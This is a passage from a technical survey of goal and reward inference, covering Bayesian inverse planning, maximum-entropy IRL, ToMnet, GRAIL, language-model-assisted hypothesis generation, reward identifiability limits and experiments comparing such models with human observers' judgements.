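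The method assumes that the agent is trying to maximise its total reward, is not exploring, and follows a fixed policy. Ramachandran and Amir note that an agent that learned its policy by reinforcement learning can meet these conditions. An agent still in training generally does not meet them.

The experiments with the Bayesian method included two imperfect agents, tested on randomly generated problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One learned by Q-learning and stopped a little short of the optimal policy, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, the Bayesian method estimated the true rewards more closely than the earlier method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Both agents, however, were nearly competent at the same problem from which the observer inferred their rewards.

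### Probabilities for whole paths

In the formulas above, a path's probability is the product of the probabilities of its separate choices, so two paths with the same length and reward can have different probabilities. As $\beta$ becomes very large, an agent heading for pink takes only shortest paths and picks at random whenever two moves are equally good. Going left twice and then up four times involves two such random choices, after which only "up" is best, so that path has a probability of 1/4. Going up four times and then left twice involves four random choices, so that path has a probability of 1/16.

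Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by assigning probabilities to whole paths:

$$P(\text{path} \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f(\text{path})}}{Z(\theta)}$$

Here $f$ is a list of *features* of the path. In the example grid, these might be the number of moves and the corner the path reached. The weights $\theta$ give the reward for each feature, so $\theta \cdot f$ is the path's total reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal rewards are now equally probable. If only the fifteen shortest paths to pink are possible, each has a probability of 1/15.

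The program learns the weights by adjusting them until the average features of the paths its model predicts match those of the observed paths. If eight out of ten observed paths end at pink, 80% of the fitted model's paths also end there. Many probability distributions would match the same averages. The *maximum-entropy* distribution spreads probability over paths as evenly as the averages allow, so one route gets more probability than another only if the features support the difference.

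When an episode can last indefinitely, the sum over whole paths can be infinite. In the example grid, each extra move multiplies the number of long paths by nearly four, while a step cost of 1 divides each path's weight by only $e \approx 2.7$. The total weight therefore grows without limit, and $Z$ has no finite value. A step cost above $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$, or a limit on path length, prevents this. Ziebart and colleagues point out that the sum can fail to converge even when every reward is negative, but that it must converge for reward weights fitted to paths that reached an end.

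They tested the model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and each trip's destination was an absorbing state. Given the start and destination, the model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance driven, compared with 77.3% for a model that assigns probabilities action by action and 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The improvement over the action-by-action model was small but statistically significant. For a short path through a grid, the choice between these two models will often matter less than the choice of $\beta$ or the list of goals.

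### Observers that learn from past behaviour

All the methods so far need a formula for how an agent with a given goal would act. In 2018, *Machine Theory of Mind* introduced ToMnet, a neural network that learns this behaviour from examples. It is trained on several past episodes from each of many agents to predict what each agent will do in a new episode. A *character net* summarises an agent's past episodes as a short list of numbers. A *mental state net* summarises what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A *prediction net* uses both summaries to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the cells it will visit.

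ToMnet does not need to infer a reward function, but when the researchers limited the character summary to two numbers, agents with the same favourite object clustered together. The network also learned to account for trade-offs between reward and distance. If an agent passed nearby objects to reach a distant one, the network predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere on a new map. This prediction was less certain if the agent had taken the closest object.

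This approach can handle trained agents whose behaviour does not fit the planning formula. The researchers trained ToMnet on 120 agents that had learned by deep reinforcement learning, which combines reinforcement learning with neural networks, and tested it on 120 others. Some agents could not see the maze, some could see nearby cells but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. ToMnet learned to tell the three types apart from their movements. It also separated the agents without memory into two groups that its designers had not known about, one that followed walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. It represented no particular favourite object for the agents that could not see, whose movements gave no evidence of one.

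ToMnet's drawback is that its predictions depend on the agents in its training set. In a simpler test with agents that moved at random, its predictions got worse when the new agents came from a different population than the training agents. The researchers did not compare its predictions with people's judgements. Nguyen and Gonzalez tested a cognitive model that predicts from stored instances of past behaviour and was intended to describe human observers.

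*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) keeps the list of goals but replaces the planner with learned policies. The program learns a policy for each goal by imitating recorded paths of agents that had that goal. Given a new path, it picks the goal whose policy predicts actions with the smallest average squared difference from the observed ones.

This helps with agents that have habits. For example, a walker in the example grid might always go sideways first when its goal is pink and up first when its goal is yellow. All its routes are as short as possible, so the planning formula leaves the probability of pink at 0.50 after a first move up, but an observer who knows the habit can tell that the goal is yellow.

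Elhadad and colleagues built a case like this in a 9-by-9 Minigrid environment with two goals. They compared three versions of GRAIL with GRAQL, which trains a Q-learning agent for each goal and assumes the observed agent behaves the same way. They scored the programs by F1, which combines missed and false identifications and is 1 when there are neither. With the first 20% to 40% of each path visible, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1, while GRAQL scored about 0.3 to 0.5, roughly what guessing would give.

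The advantage was less consistent in their other tests. With six possible goals and 30% of each path visible, the average scores were:

| Observed paths | GRAQL | GRAIL, behavioural cloning | GRAIL, GAIL | GRAIL, AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Needless turns added | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

GRAIL has three versions, which learn from recorded paths in different ways. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions directly, while GAIL and AIRL train a policy against a second program that tries to tell imitated paths from real ones. When the agent took the shortest route, behavioural cloning did worse than GRAQL, whose assumptions about the agent were already correct. When the agent made needless turns, all three versions did better than GRAQL. Each goal had only seven training paths and three test paths, made by the same script, so the experiment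 shows that GRAIL can recognise a habit that appeared in its training paths.

GRAIL also needs recorded paths from agents whose goals are already known. Such recordings may not exist for a newly trained agent whose goal is uncertain.

### Language models as a source of hypotheses

A person watching someone leave a restaurant can think of explanations that no experimenter put on a list. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to generate such explanations, in the form of hypotheses about what the agent prefers, and to estimate how likely each possible action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule, combining these estimates with the priors to compute the posterior.

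The researchers tested the method on written descriptions of an agent walking between rooms to reach a Chinese, Mexican or Japanese restaurant. In one version, the agent walks past the Chinese restaurant, gets close enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, and goes back to eat Chinese food. The best explanation is that it likes Japanese food most, then Chinese, then Mexican. With GPT-4o as the language model and 20 hypotheses, the method gave this explanation a probability of 48.4%. GPT-4o alone gave it 1.2% when asked for the probabilities directly (*zero-shot* prompting) and 11.9% when asked to reason step by step (*chain-of-thought* prompting).

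In another version the Japanese restaurant is open, but the agent still turns back, so its behaviour doesn't clearly show a preference. The method put 41.8% of its probability on three hypotheses of weak or inconsistent preference, including that the agent chose at random. The language model had therefore added an option similar to aimless wandering, which the list of two corners lacked.

A second study used ten paths and seven language models. Gelpí and colleagues compared the resulting posteriors with those of an optimal model, a program that applies Bayes' rule to the exact rules of the task. Some of the correlations were:

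| Language model | Full method | Language model also computes the posterior | Chain of thought | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | −0.02 | −0.21 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3-8B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.04 | −0.11 |

GPT-4o could do the final arithmetic itself, so its improvement came from considering the hypotheses and actions one at a time. GPT-3.5 also needed the code to compute the posterior. Both models are old by 2026 standards, and the low scores for direct prompts may not apply to current ones.

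GPT-4o's correlation of 0.94 is with the optimal model, and the researchers had no human judgements for this task. They argue that the method probably matches human intuition, because people's answers correlated strongly with a Bayesian model in an earlier, similar experiment. This evidence is indirect, since people and the language model may differ from the optimal model in different cases.

Another of their tests uses questions from MMToM-QA, a benchmark in which someone searches for objects in a flat and the observer must infer what they are looking for. People answered 74.0% of the questions correctly, the method with GPT-4 67.5%, and GPT-4 alone 34.0%. People did better than the method when the searcher had a false belief (76.7% against 46.6%), but worse when the searcher had just updated a belief (65.0% against 80.4%).

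## When does a path leave the goal undecided?

In the calculation above, two moves to the left made pink almost certain because the observer already knew that exactly one corner held 10 points, how many points the agent lost per move, and how reliably it chose good moves. Without that knowledge, the same path fits many goals. An observer can remove some of the ambiguity by watching longer or changing the grid, but some would remain no matter how long they watched.

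### Moves that serve both goals

As the earlier calculation showed, a move up the middle column of the example grid gives no evidence of which corner is the agent's goal. An agent that goes up four times before turning left therefore gives the observer no evidence for the first two-thirds of its route, while an agent that turns left at once gives some with its first move. Both reach pink in six moves, so the difference doesn't come from how well they plan or how much they value pink.

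How soon the observer learns the goal on this grid depends partly on luck. A perfect planner that chooses at random between equally good moves turns on its first move half the time, but one time in sixteen it does not turn until its fifth.

### Distance and reward

Let $R_P$ and $R_Y$ be the rewards at pink and yellow, $d_P$ and $d_Y$ the number of moves to each, and $c$ the cost of a move. If both squares are stop states, a perfect planner walks to yellow only when $R_Y - c\,d_Y \ge R_P - c\,d_P$, or

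$$R_P - R_Y \le c\,(d_P - d_Y)$$

Suppose yellow is two moves away, pink is six, and each move reduces the agent's total reward by 1. If the agent takes yellow, an observer can conclude only that pink's reward exceeds yellow's by at most 4. Pink could be worth 10 and yellow 8, or pink could be worth nothing, so the observer can't tell whether yellow has the larger reward. If the distances are equal, the choice does reveal which reward is larger, but not by how much.

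To learn the size of the difference, the observer can vary the starting point. With the two squares in the top corners, moving the start along the bottom row changes the extra distance to pink in steps of two:

| Start column | Extra moves to pink | If the agent takes pink | If the agent takes yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | $R_P - R_Y \ge -4$ | $R_P - R_Y \le -4$ |
| 2 | −2 | $R_P - R_Y \ge -2$ | $R_P - R_Y \le -2$ |
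| 3 | 0 | $R_P - R_Y \ge 0$ | $R_P - R_Y \le 0$ |
| 4 | 2 | $R_P - R_Y \ge 2$ | $R_P - R_Y \le 2$ |
| 5 | 4 | $R_P - R_Y \ge 4$ | $R_P - R_Y \le 4$ |

If pink is worth 10 and yellow 7, the agent takes pink from columns 1 to 4 and yellow from column 5, so an observer can infer that their values differ by 2 to 4. If yellow is worth 3, the agent takes pink from every column, and the observer learns only that the difference is at least 4. Measuring the difference more precisely would require a wider grid or a higher step cost.

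These bounds assume that the agent never errs, that the observer knows the step cost, and that the agent prefers nearer goals because of that cost. If the agent instead has no step cost and a discount factor of 0.9, its path limits the ratio of the rewards but not their difference. For example, if it chooses yellow at two moves over pink at six, and both rewards are positive, pink is worth at most $1/0.9^4 \approx 1.52$ times as much as yellow.

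The agent's discounting also matters when an observer uses the inferred rewards to predict the behaviour of someone else, or of the same person on a more patient day. If the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 takes pink, then pink is worth at least 1.52 times as much as yellow. An agent with the same rewards but a factor of 0.5 would take pink only if it were worth at least 16 times as much, so the observer cannot predict the second agent's choice from the first agent's walk alone. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves more generally that, for some environments, even complete knowledge of how an agent behaves under one discounting rule leaves its rewards too ambiguous to predict its behaviour under another. This is a problem for value learning, which often aims to find out what an impulsive person would choose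 if they planned consistently.

### What the ending hides

Once an agent reaches a stop state, it collects no more rewards and the observer gets no more evidence about its preferences. If a blue square is added at the same distance as the pink and yellow ones, the agent could rank the three in six possible orders. Walking to pink rules out four of them, but the observer still can't tell whether the agent would take yellow or blue if pink were blocked. With five equally distant squares, one walk leaves 24 of the 120 possible orders.

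*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly which reward functions remain possible when an observer has unlimited data of a given kind. An optimal agent's paths constrain rewards mainly in the states it visits. Elsewhere, the rewards can be almost anything, as long as they don't make leaving the observed route worthwhile. In the example grid, if an agent always walks from the bottom middle to a pink square worth 10, a yellow square could be worth 10, 0 or −1,000.

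The paths of an agent that makes mistakes reveal more about its goal, because sooner or later it tries everything. Skalse and colleagues show that the paths of a noisy agent, one that follows the formula with $\beta$, eventually carry information about every reachable part of the map. This can take a long time. With $\beta$ at 1 and the 10 points at pink, an agent next to yellow in the top row steps into it about once in 4,500 visits.

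### Rewards that no path can separate

If the step cost and every reward are zero, every path is optimal, so even an agent with nothing to gain anywhere could walk directly to pink. This is a small problem for a Bayesian observer, because an agent with no rewards would move at random and would take a particular six-move walk with a probability of 1 in 4,096. Multiplying all the rewards and costs by the same positive number also leaves the best paths unchanged, and an observer can infer the scale from a noisy agent's errors only if they already know $\beta$.

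Potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move, can change the reward function much more without changing the optimal paths. In the original example, pink is worth 10 points, yellow is worth nothing and the step cost is 1. Suppose each cell's potential is its value in the table at the start of the report, with zero at both stop squares. Each move along a shortest route to pink, including the step into pink, then earns 0. A move away from pink earns −2, and stepping into yellow from the cell to its left earns −8. The new reward function has no prize at pink, only penalties for going the wrong way.

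A noisy agent's moves would not reveal the difference. Shaping lowers the total for all four actions in a cell by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the agent chooses each move with the same probability as before. Skalse and colleagues prove that even with unlimited observation of such an agent on one map, an observer cannot determine the shaping.

Shaping can obscure where along the route an agent earns its reward, but it cannot change how much better one ending is than another. Both squares are stop states with a potential of zero, so shaping changes the total for every complete walk from the same start by the same amount. Here it subtracts 4, so the six-move walk to pink falls from 4 to 0 and the six-move walk to yellow falls from −6 to −10, which leaves the gap at 10.

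Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping and positive rescaling always preserve the optimal policy, and that any other change may alter it unless one assumes something about the environment. Using a single grid is such an assumption, so an observer who sees only one map cannot rule out many other changes, such as lowering yellow's reward to −1,000. Behaviour on a different map may reveal them. Skalse and colleagues therefore suggest combining behaviour from several environments.

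Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the observer will use the reward function. An observer who only wants to predict where the agent will go after someone rearranges the walls doesn't need to tell the shaped and unshaped rewards apart, because both lead to the same prediction. The difference does matter for describing the agent's goal, since "it wants pink" and "it avoids moving away from the corner" are quite different descriptions.

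Skalse and colleagues also show that if a new map changes what the actions do, the inferred rewards for the changed moves can be arbitrary. They let the reward for a move depend on the cell where the agent lands. On the original map, "up" always leads to the cell above, so no behaviour there can show what the agent would earn if "up" took it somewhere else. The path does not rule out this problem, though an experimenter can do so by assuming that reward depends only on the colour of a square.

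### The same path from different planners

All of this takes for granted that the agent is trying, more or less competently, to get what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens without that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. An observer sees only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$, and many pairs produce the same one. Here are four for an agent that walks straight to pink:

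| Planner | Reward function | What someone who wanted to help would do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the moves with the highest total | +10 at pink, −1 per move | Clear the way to pink |
| Picks the moves with the lowest total | −10 at pink, +1 per move | Keep the agent away from pink |
| Makes these moves whatever the rewards are | Zero everywhere | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the agent in fact makes, 0 for any other | Let it go on making those moves |

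Any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces that policy. Observing the agent on more grids does not help, since a planner can be paired with any reward function to match the agent's behaviour on all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching the agent would add no information. They draw on an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does without knowing the reward function, its loss under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible loss.

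They contrast this with two milder kinds of ambiguity from work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. The first, which they call unproblematic, comes from rescaling the rewards or adding a constant to them. The second disappears if the observer sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of transitions. However, adding a constant is not harmless in a grid with stop squares, as the survival bonus showed.

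The natural answer to a flood of possible explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. Their argument that this fails has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits the agent also yields its policy, by applying $p$ to $R$. From the policy, a few more lines of code produce the odd pairs in the last two rows of the table. Those pairs are therefore almost as short as the shortest pair that fits.
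2. Reversing the sign of the reward and the direction of the planner takes very little code. Every sensible explanation thus has a mirror image of similar length, with the opposite preferences.
3. The explanation that people would find sensible is probably much longer than the shortest one, because it has to say which of the agent's actions are mistakes, and how large each mistake is.

The first two steps depend on the programming language. In a contrived language, the single character "0" could stand for the correct pair, and every other pair could take millions of characters. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and restrict the claim to languages that can express their operations briefly. Even then, a simplicity prior can favor one pair over another that is "almost as short". A standard simplicity prior halves the probability for each extra bit, so a pair only ten bits longer starts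 out about a thousand times less probable.

The third step is therefore crucial, but they conjecture it rather than prove it. In support, they cite the intricacy of human biases, disagreement between cultures and individuals about what is rational, and the long failure to find a simple theory. A critic can accept all of this and still doubt the conclusion, because the sensible pair may be very complex and yet be the shortest way to generate a person's behaviour, if wants and imperfect planning are what generate it. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer, because a program would have to run the sensible pair first to obtain the policy. The conjecture seems likely for people, whose brains probably don't contain separate modules for rewards and planning, but this is a judgement about minds that the mathematics doesn't establish.

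The opposite interpretation, in which the agent minimises the numbers in its program instead of maximising them, is harder to dismiss. A program that minimises penalties needs no more code than one that maximises rewards, and both are ordinary ways to write a route planner. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to choose between reading the numbers as how much the agent likes things and reading them as how much it dislikes them.

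More evidence about the agent, such as what it says, might help. A daily smoker who talks of wanting to quit gives the observer a reason to treat the smoking as a lapse. But speaking is also behaviour, and it counts as evidence of preference only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call premises like this *normative assumptions*. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want and where others are irrational.

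In goal-inference experiments, researchers assume that the agent tends to choose actions that serve its goal. They either tell participants this or use a planning formula with a positive $\beta$. If a planning program chooses the agent's actions, the researchers can also read the reward function in the code, but a trained agent might not contain one.

### When irrational behaviour is more informative

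If the observer does know how an agent falls short of perfect planning, the shortcomings can help the observer infer its goal. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of bias, each at several strengths. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes, and some chose noisily according to $\beta$. Simulation provided a known reward function to check the inferences against, which would not have been available with real people.

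The experiments began with 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. A program received up to 30 moves by a biased agent, along with the type and strength of the bias, and used Bayes' rule to infer the agent's reward function. For seven of the eight biases, at least one strength led to more accurate inferences than perfectly rational behaviour did. The exception was a bias in how people perceive gains and losses.

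The results were similar in a 5-by-5 grid with holes and two reward squares, where an episode ends when the agent reaches a hole or a reward. The agent moves in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to one side otherwise. In one layout, the larger reward is worth 4 and lies beyond a hole, while the smaller is nearby and worth either 0 or 1. The rational agent walks around the hole to the larger reward in both cases, so its path gives no information about the smaller reward's value. An agent that looks only five steps ahead takes the nearby reward when it is worth 1 and behaves differently when it is worth 0, so an observer can tell the two cases apart.

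Noise helps for a related reason. A perfect planner always picks the better of two options, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. With $\beta$ at 1, a noisy agent picks the better option about 73% of the time when the difference is 1 point and 95% when it is 3, so the frequency of its mistakes reveals the size of the difference. Chan and colleagues prove that in some problems a rational agent's behaviour carries no information about the reward, while a noisy agent's complete policy identifies it exactly. But an observer needs many choices to estimate these frequencies, and a short walk contains few.

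The advantage disappears if the observer has the wrong model of the agent. In the grid with yellow two moves away and pink six, an agent that looks only five moves ahead takes yellow because it doesn't consider pink. An observer who assumes the agent plans well applies the distance inequality and concludes that pink is worth at most 4 more than yellow, when pink could be worth 100. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased agent as merely noisy sometimes gave worse results than ignoring its behaviour and keeping the prior. An approximately correct model was often enough to do better than assuming noise. Assuming the right bias at the wrong strength usually did better, as did mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another.

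These findings do not contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Chan and colleagues gave their program the planner, which cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. One way to learn the planner is to watch the agent in tasks where the reward is known. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) used navigation tasks with known rewards to estimate a simulated user's false beliefs about what actions do, then used those beliefs to infer unknown rewards from the user's behaviour. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were correct failed to learn the rewards. Their approach still assumes that the person wants the known reward and plans the same way when the reward is unknown.

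### How to build a diagnostic grid

A grid is diagnostic if the candidate goals predict different paths. An experimenter can check this before showing the grid to participants by computing the likely paths for each goal and finding the first move where they differ.

Placing two squares at equal distances from the agent's start shows which one it values more, and then varying the distances, as in the table of starting columns, shows roughly how much more. The experimenter should also show the mirror image of each layout, because otherwise an agent that habitually turns left will look like one that wants whatever is on the left.

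Observers can infer the goal sooner if the routes branch early. In the example grid, one wall directly above the start is enough. The agent can no longer begin by going up, so it has to turn towards one corner or the other, and both squares are still six moves away. Early branching helps most when observers judge an agent before it finishes, and adds little once they have seen it enter a stop square.

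*Show the same agent in several layouts.* One walk to the pink square in the top-left corner fits an agent that wants pink, one that wants that corner, one that takes the nearest square, and one that repeats a fixed sequence of four moves up and two left. Two more layouts give different predictions:

| What drives the agent | Original grid | Colours swapped | Start moved to column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
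| Wants pink, by more than 4 points | pink | pink | pink |
| Wants the top-left corner, by more than 4 points | pink | yellow | pink |
| Takes the nearest square | either | either | yellow |
| Repeats its old moves | pink | yellow | yellow |

An agent that takes the nearest square may by chance produce the same three results as one that repeats its old moves, so the experimenter should run the tied layouts more than once. Using several layouts also limits how easily false beliefs can explain the agent's actions. Reddy and colleagues point out that with a single task, an observer can explain any action by supposing that the agent expected it to lead straight to the target. It is much harder to come up with a belief that fits the agent's actions in several tasks.

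Swapping the colours of the squares shows whether the agent prefers pink or the place where pink was. Removing the pink square sends the agent to its second choice, and removing that square too sends it to its third, so a perfect planner reveals its full order of preference among $n$ equally distant squares in $n - 1$ walks. A trained agent's walks are harder to interpret, because its training may never have covered a goal in the new place.

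## How accurately do people infer the goals of agents that plan?

People usually identify a planning agent's goal correctly when its path leads to that goal, but they do worse when the agent has misread the map and ends up somewhere else. In the clearest test, 98% or 99% of participants gave the right answer in three easy cases, and 70% did in a hard one. Most experiments report how closely people's answers match those of a computer model, rather than how many people answered correctly.

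*Agreement* is how closely people's answers match a model's probabilities, while *accuracy* is how often people name the agent's true goal. Someone can agree with a good model and still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the example grid wants yellow but steps left by mistake after its first move up. With $\beta$ at 1, this happens about 6% of the time. A Bayesian observer then gives pink a probability of 0.88, and a person who gives the same answer agrees perfectly with the model even though the goal is yellow.

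Researchers usually measure agreement with a correlation, $r$, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. A correlation doesn't measure how confident people are overall. As the agent moves up, left and left, the model's probabilities for pink are 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. If a cautious observer answered 0.50, 0.69 and 0.74, the correlation would still be 1, even though those answers are only half as far from 0.50 as the model's.

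None of the agents in the experiments below learned from reward. A planning program or the researchers themselves prepared the paths.

### Three experiments with aliens

Baker and colleagues told participants that they would watch videos of an intelligent alien species. Each alien appeared as a small circle that left a trail and could move up, down, sideways or diagonally. In the first two experiments, the grid was 17 squares wide and 9 high, with three possible goals marked A, B and C. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some versions it had a gap that the alien could pass through.

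In the first experiment, 16 participants watched 99 clips that paused before the alien reached a goal. They chose the most likely goal, then rated each of the others against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to add up to 1 and averaged them across participants. Because the correlations use these averages, they don't measure how much individuals disagreed.

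In the second experiment, 16 people saw a longer stretch of the alien's path and judged which goal it "had in mind" at an earlier point, marked with a red cross. In the third, 23 people saw an alien reach a single visible goal and then predicted which of two routes it would take from a new starting point.

The researchers compared the answers with the four models described earlier: one fixed goal, a goal that may change, a goal with a possible subgoal on the way, and a rule that uses only the latest move. They used a form of cross-validation to stop a model from winning merely because it had more parameters to adjust. The average correlations were:

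| Task | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the goal during the walk | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal in retrospect | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The latest-move rule reached a correlation of 0.96 in the first experiment, almost as high as the best model, so a high correlation is not by itself good evidence that people do inverse planning. All four models made similar predictions for most clips, and differed mainly on clips in which the wall had a gap.

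Goal A was in the top-right corner and goal B in the bottom-right. Without a gap in the wall, the alien had to go over the wall to reach either goal, and people rated A and B about equally until it had passed the wall. With a gap, the shortest way to B led through it. When an alien went over the wall anyway, people lowered their rating of B, apparently because an alien heading for B would have taken the shortcut. After ten moves, the alien's most recent steps fitted A and B equally well, but people still rated A nearly twice as likely. The latest-move rule, which doesn't include the earlier detour, gave the two goals nearly equal ratings.

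If the alien then turned towards B, people switched their guess to B. The changing-goal model and the latest-move rule did the same. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it counted all the earlier moves as evidence against B, and the subgoal model shifted only weakly. Of the four models, only the changing-goal model matched people's guesses both before and after the turn.

In the second experiment, the fixed-goal and subgoal models could produce only one answer per path, whichever point the cross marked. People's answers varied from point to point, so their correlations with those two models were low.

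The changing-goal model also had to assume a less reliable alien to best fit people's answers in the second experiment, with $\beta$ falling from 2 in the first experiment to 0.5. If a straight move carries a penalty of 1, a step directly away from the goal is about 2% as likely as a step towards it when $\beta$ is 2, but about 37% as likely when $\beta$ is 0.5. The best-fitting chance of a goal change per move also rose, from 0.25 to 0.65. Baker and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have contributed by describing scientists as "not sure how the aliens decide where to go". How reliable people think an agent is may therefore depend on how an experimenter introduces it, as well as on how it moves.

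The third experiment tested whether people would infer that an alien wanted to stop somewhere on the way to its goal. Some aliens passed through a particular square on a detour that neither the wall nor the goal explained. From a new starting point, an alien that wanted to visit that square would take a detour again, while one that had just wandered would go straight to the goal. People predicted another detour more strongly when the first had been long, and when several paths from different starting points had passed through the same square. When the wall explained the bend in the path, they mostly predicted the direct route.

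The subgoal model matched these predictions well. The fixed-goal model always predicted the direct route, and the changing-goal model treated the detour as a change of goal, so it predicted more such changes.

No single model best matched people's answers in all three experiments, so how do people know what kind of goal to look for? Baker and colleagues propose that people work this out from the paths themselves. In each experiment, the model that best matched people's answers also assigned the highest probability to the aliens' paths. This explanation is reasonable, but with only three experiments it is hard to rule out that the tasks and instructions led people to look for different kinds of goal.

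The study reports only agreement. An accuracy score would have been hard to interpret because a sensible answer could be wrong. The researchers built each path by choosing a destination and a way past the wall. When an alien went over a wall with a gap and later turned down towards B, its destination, the sensible answer during the first part of the walk was A or C.

### Agents that plan a little at a time

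Those models allow only for errors in single moves, but people's plans can also fail, as when they leave home without their keys. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans a little, acts on the plan, and then plans again.

One experiment compared the model with people in a maze called Doors, Keys & Gems. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, some of them behind locked doors, and each key works only once. An agent that uses a key on the wrong door can make its goal permanently unreachable.

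The simulated agent plans with A* search, a standard route-finding method. It gives each position $s$ a score $f(s)$, which is the cost of getting there plus an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It then tends to explore positions with low scores first:

$$P(\text{explore } s) \propto e^{-f(s)/\tau}$$

where $\tau$ controls the randomness of the search. At the setting used in most of the tests, 0.1, a position with a score one point worse is about 22,000 times less likely to come next, so the search itself makes few random errors. Most of the agent's mistakes come from stopping too soon. It draws a random limit on how many positions to explore, 38 on average, and when it reaches the limit it follows the partial plan it has. It searches again when that plan runs out or something unexpected happens. The distance estimate ignores locked doors, so the agent may walk right up to a gem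 without the keys it needs.

The observer in this study is a program called Sequential Inverse Plan Search. It keeps several guesses, each pairing a possible goal with a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, it gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the move and extends only the plans that have run out. It can also discard poor guesses and try new ones. Unlike Baker and colleagues' models, it does not need to work out the best action in every state before it starts.

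On one path, the agent collects a key and opens a door, so the yellow gem looks like its goal. It then turns back for a second key that it needs for the blue gem. At that point, both people and the program switched to blue, and the correlation between their judgments on this path was 0.99. The correlation with people's judgments was 0.80 for the comparison method, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning with the usual $\beta$ formula. This method continued to give yellow a high probability because its model allowed for the return journey to be random steps that happened to undo earlier ones.

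The comparison method did worse still when a plan failed completely. In one case, the agent used its only key on the first of the doors guarding the blue gem and could no longer reach any gem. The new program correctly inferred that the blue gem was the goal. The comparison method had favoured red, and its probabilities stopped changing once every gem was out of reach, because no move could bring the agent closer to any goal.

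The human evidence comes from a pilot study in which eight people inferred agents' goals from ten paths, six of them inefficient or failed, giving an answer every six time steps. Across all ten, the program's correlation with the average human answer was 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the comparison method. The researchers designed the paths to show notable mistakes, so the difference would probably be smaller for agents that walk directly to their goals.

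Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also report accuracy, but only for programs. Their results show that a more accurate program can be less human-like. Another program, based on plan recognition as planning, repeatedly computes the best way to reach each possible goal. Three-quarters of the way along efficient paths through the gem maze, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.70 for Sequential Inverse Plan Search. But on the path with the turn back, it gave yellow too high a probability and was slow to shift to blue, so its answers were less like people's.

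### Mistaken goals and slips

People also make mistakes unrelated to planning, such as dropping a block or misspelling a word. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to the model. The modeled agent occasionally takes a random action instead of the one it planned, and it can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. This paper and the previous one both call the walker an "agent", which could mean a person or a machine.

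In the first experiment, 20 online participants watched an agent follow 16 paths through the gem maze. Some paths were efficient, while others included a few false steps, a plan that required turning back, or a plan that permanently wasted the keys. At each pause, participants selected the gem they thought was most likely to be the agent's goal, or several gems if they seemed equally likely, and the researchers converted these choices to probabilities.

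In one of the failed plans, the agent used a key to open the first door on the way to the red gem, instead of collecting the two other keys first. People correctly named red as the goal as soon as the door opened, although they could see that the agent would never get there. A model with only the $\beta$ formula shifted probability from red to yellow, the only gem the agent could reach without a key.

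Alanqary and colleagues report that, over all 16 paths, the full model matched people's answers more closely than the simpler models did, including versions with one kind of mistake removed. Without random slips, the model did much worse on paths that contained false steps. Models with only random slips did slightly better than the full model on those paths but much worse on failed plans. People therefore seem to allow for both kinds of mistake when they infer goals.

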